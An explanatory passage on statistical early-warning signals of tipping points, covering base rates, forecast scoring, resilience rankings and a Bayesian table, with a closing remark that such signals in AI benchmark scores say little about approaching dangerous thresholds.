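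The prosecutor's fallacy is named for the courtroom error of confusing the chance of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the chance of innocence given the evidence. Suppose a signal appears in 80% of systems approaching a tipping point and in 30% of the others. If 5% of systems are approaching one, a signal raises the chance that a given system is among them from 5% to only about 12%, because false alarms from the other 95% far outnumber the correct warnings. If half of all systems are approaching one, a signal raises the chance from 50% to 73%.

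Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with replicates avoid the error entirely. The researchers choose the systems before any have collapsed and can leave some undisturbed.

### Forecasts with a deadline

Defenders of the method accept much of this. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, including Ashwin, argue in *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) that a warning without a date cannot be tested, since the collapse might always come later. They propose forecasting whether a system will tip within a fixed time. An analyst estimates the recovery rate so far, extends its trend to the deadline and issues a warning if the result falls below a cut-off. They would choose the cut-off by testing it on systems that tipped and on others that did not.

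Their score is the share of tipping systems that got a warning plus the share of stable systems that got none, minus one. The signal in the example above scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Whether a warning is worth acting on also depends on the cost of the precaution. If a precaution costs one unit and prevents a loss of 20, it is worth taking whenever the chance of tipping is above 5%, so even a warning that is right only 12% of the time is worth acting on. A free precaution is worth taking without a warning. Proverbio and colleagues similarly think that an imperfect alert a month early could help a beekeeper.

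The forecasts assume the trend will continue, and Ashwin and colleagues work through cases where it does not. The pressure on the system may reverse, or a part of the system that used to recover quickly may suddenly become the slowest to recover. The system may also be too far from the fold for the simple formula to apply. Du Plessis and colleagues acknowledge there is no accepted way to put a probability on the method's assumptions. For future climate tipping points, they would have to rely heavily on simulated examples.

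Scheffer has scaled back his claims further. In a 2017 interview with Resource, the magazine of Wageningen University, he said that a shift can never be predicted because chance plays a part in it. His group now speaks of "indicators of resilience" and uses them to judge whether a system is losing vitality. A manager with ten similar lakes could start by protecting the one that recovers most slowly, without knowing whether any of them has a fold or when it would tip.

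Ranking systems by resilience is a more modest and sounder use of the signals, but it still needs evidence. The lakes must be comparable, because a windier lake can have higher variance without being less resilient. AUC measures how well a signal ranks systems, and by that measure variance and autocorrelation ranked the ten hives no better than chance. Directly measured recovery times would be a safer basis for ranking lakes, or teams that have lost access to an AI tool.

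### What to infer from a signal, or from none

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on the length of the record and on how likely a fold was beforehand. The calculation below uses a false-alarm rate of 5% and the previous section's detection rates for a threefold slowing in recovery, which were 17% with six points in each window and 89% with 100.

| Chance beforehand that a fold is near | Points in each window | Chance after a signal | Chance after no signal |
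|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 77% | 47% |
| 50% | 100 | 95% | 10% |
| 5% | 6 | 15% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 100 | 48% | 0.6% |

With a short record, the absence of a signal gives almost no reassurance. Even the long-record figures are optimistic, because the 5% false-alarm rate counts only false alarms that arise by chance. If gradual declines, changing disturbances and altered measurements raise that rate to 30%, the 48% in the last row falls to about 14%.

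An early-warning signal in a system of unknown structure therefore justifies further study. To show whether a fold lies ahead, researchers need to test directly how the system recovers from disturbance and find evidence on whether its feedback is strong enough to produce one.

The absence of a signal is informative only if the system meets the theory's conditions and the record is long. In that case, the measured variable is probably not close to a fold, though the system could still tip in one of the ways that give no warning.

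Scores from successive AI models have no known restoring force. Early-warning signals would be just as likely to be absent from those scores whether or not AI was approaching a dangerous threshold, so their absence should not change anyone's estimate of how likely that is. A rise in the scores' variance or autocorrelation should change the estimate very little, because other causes could easily produce one.
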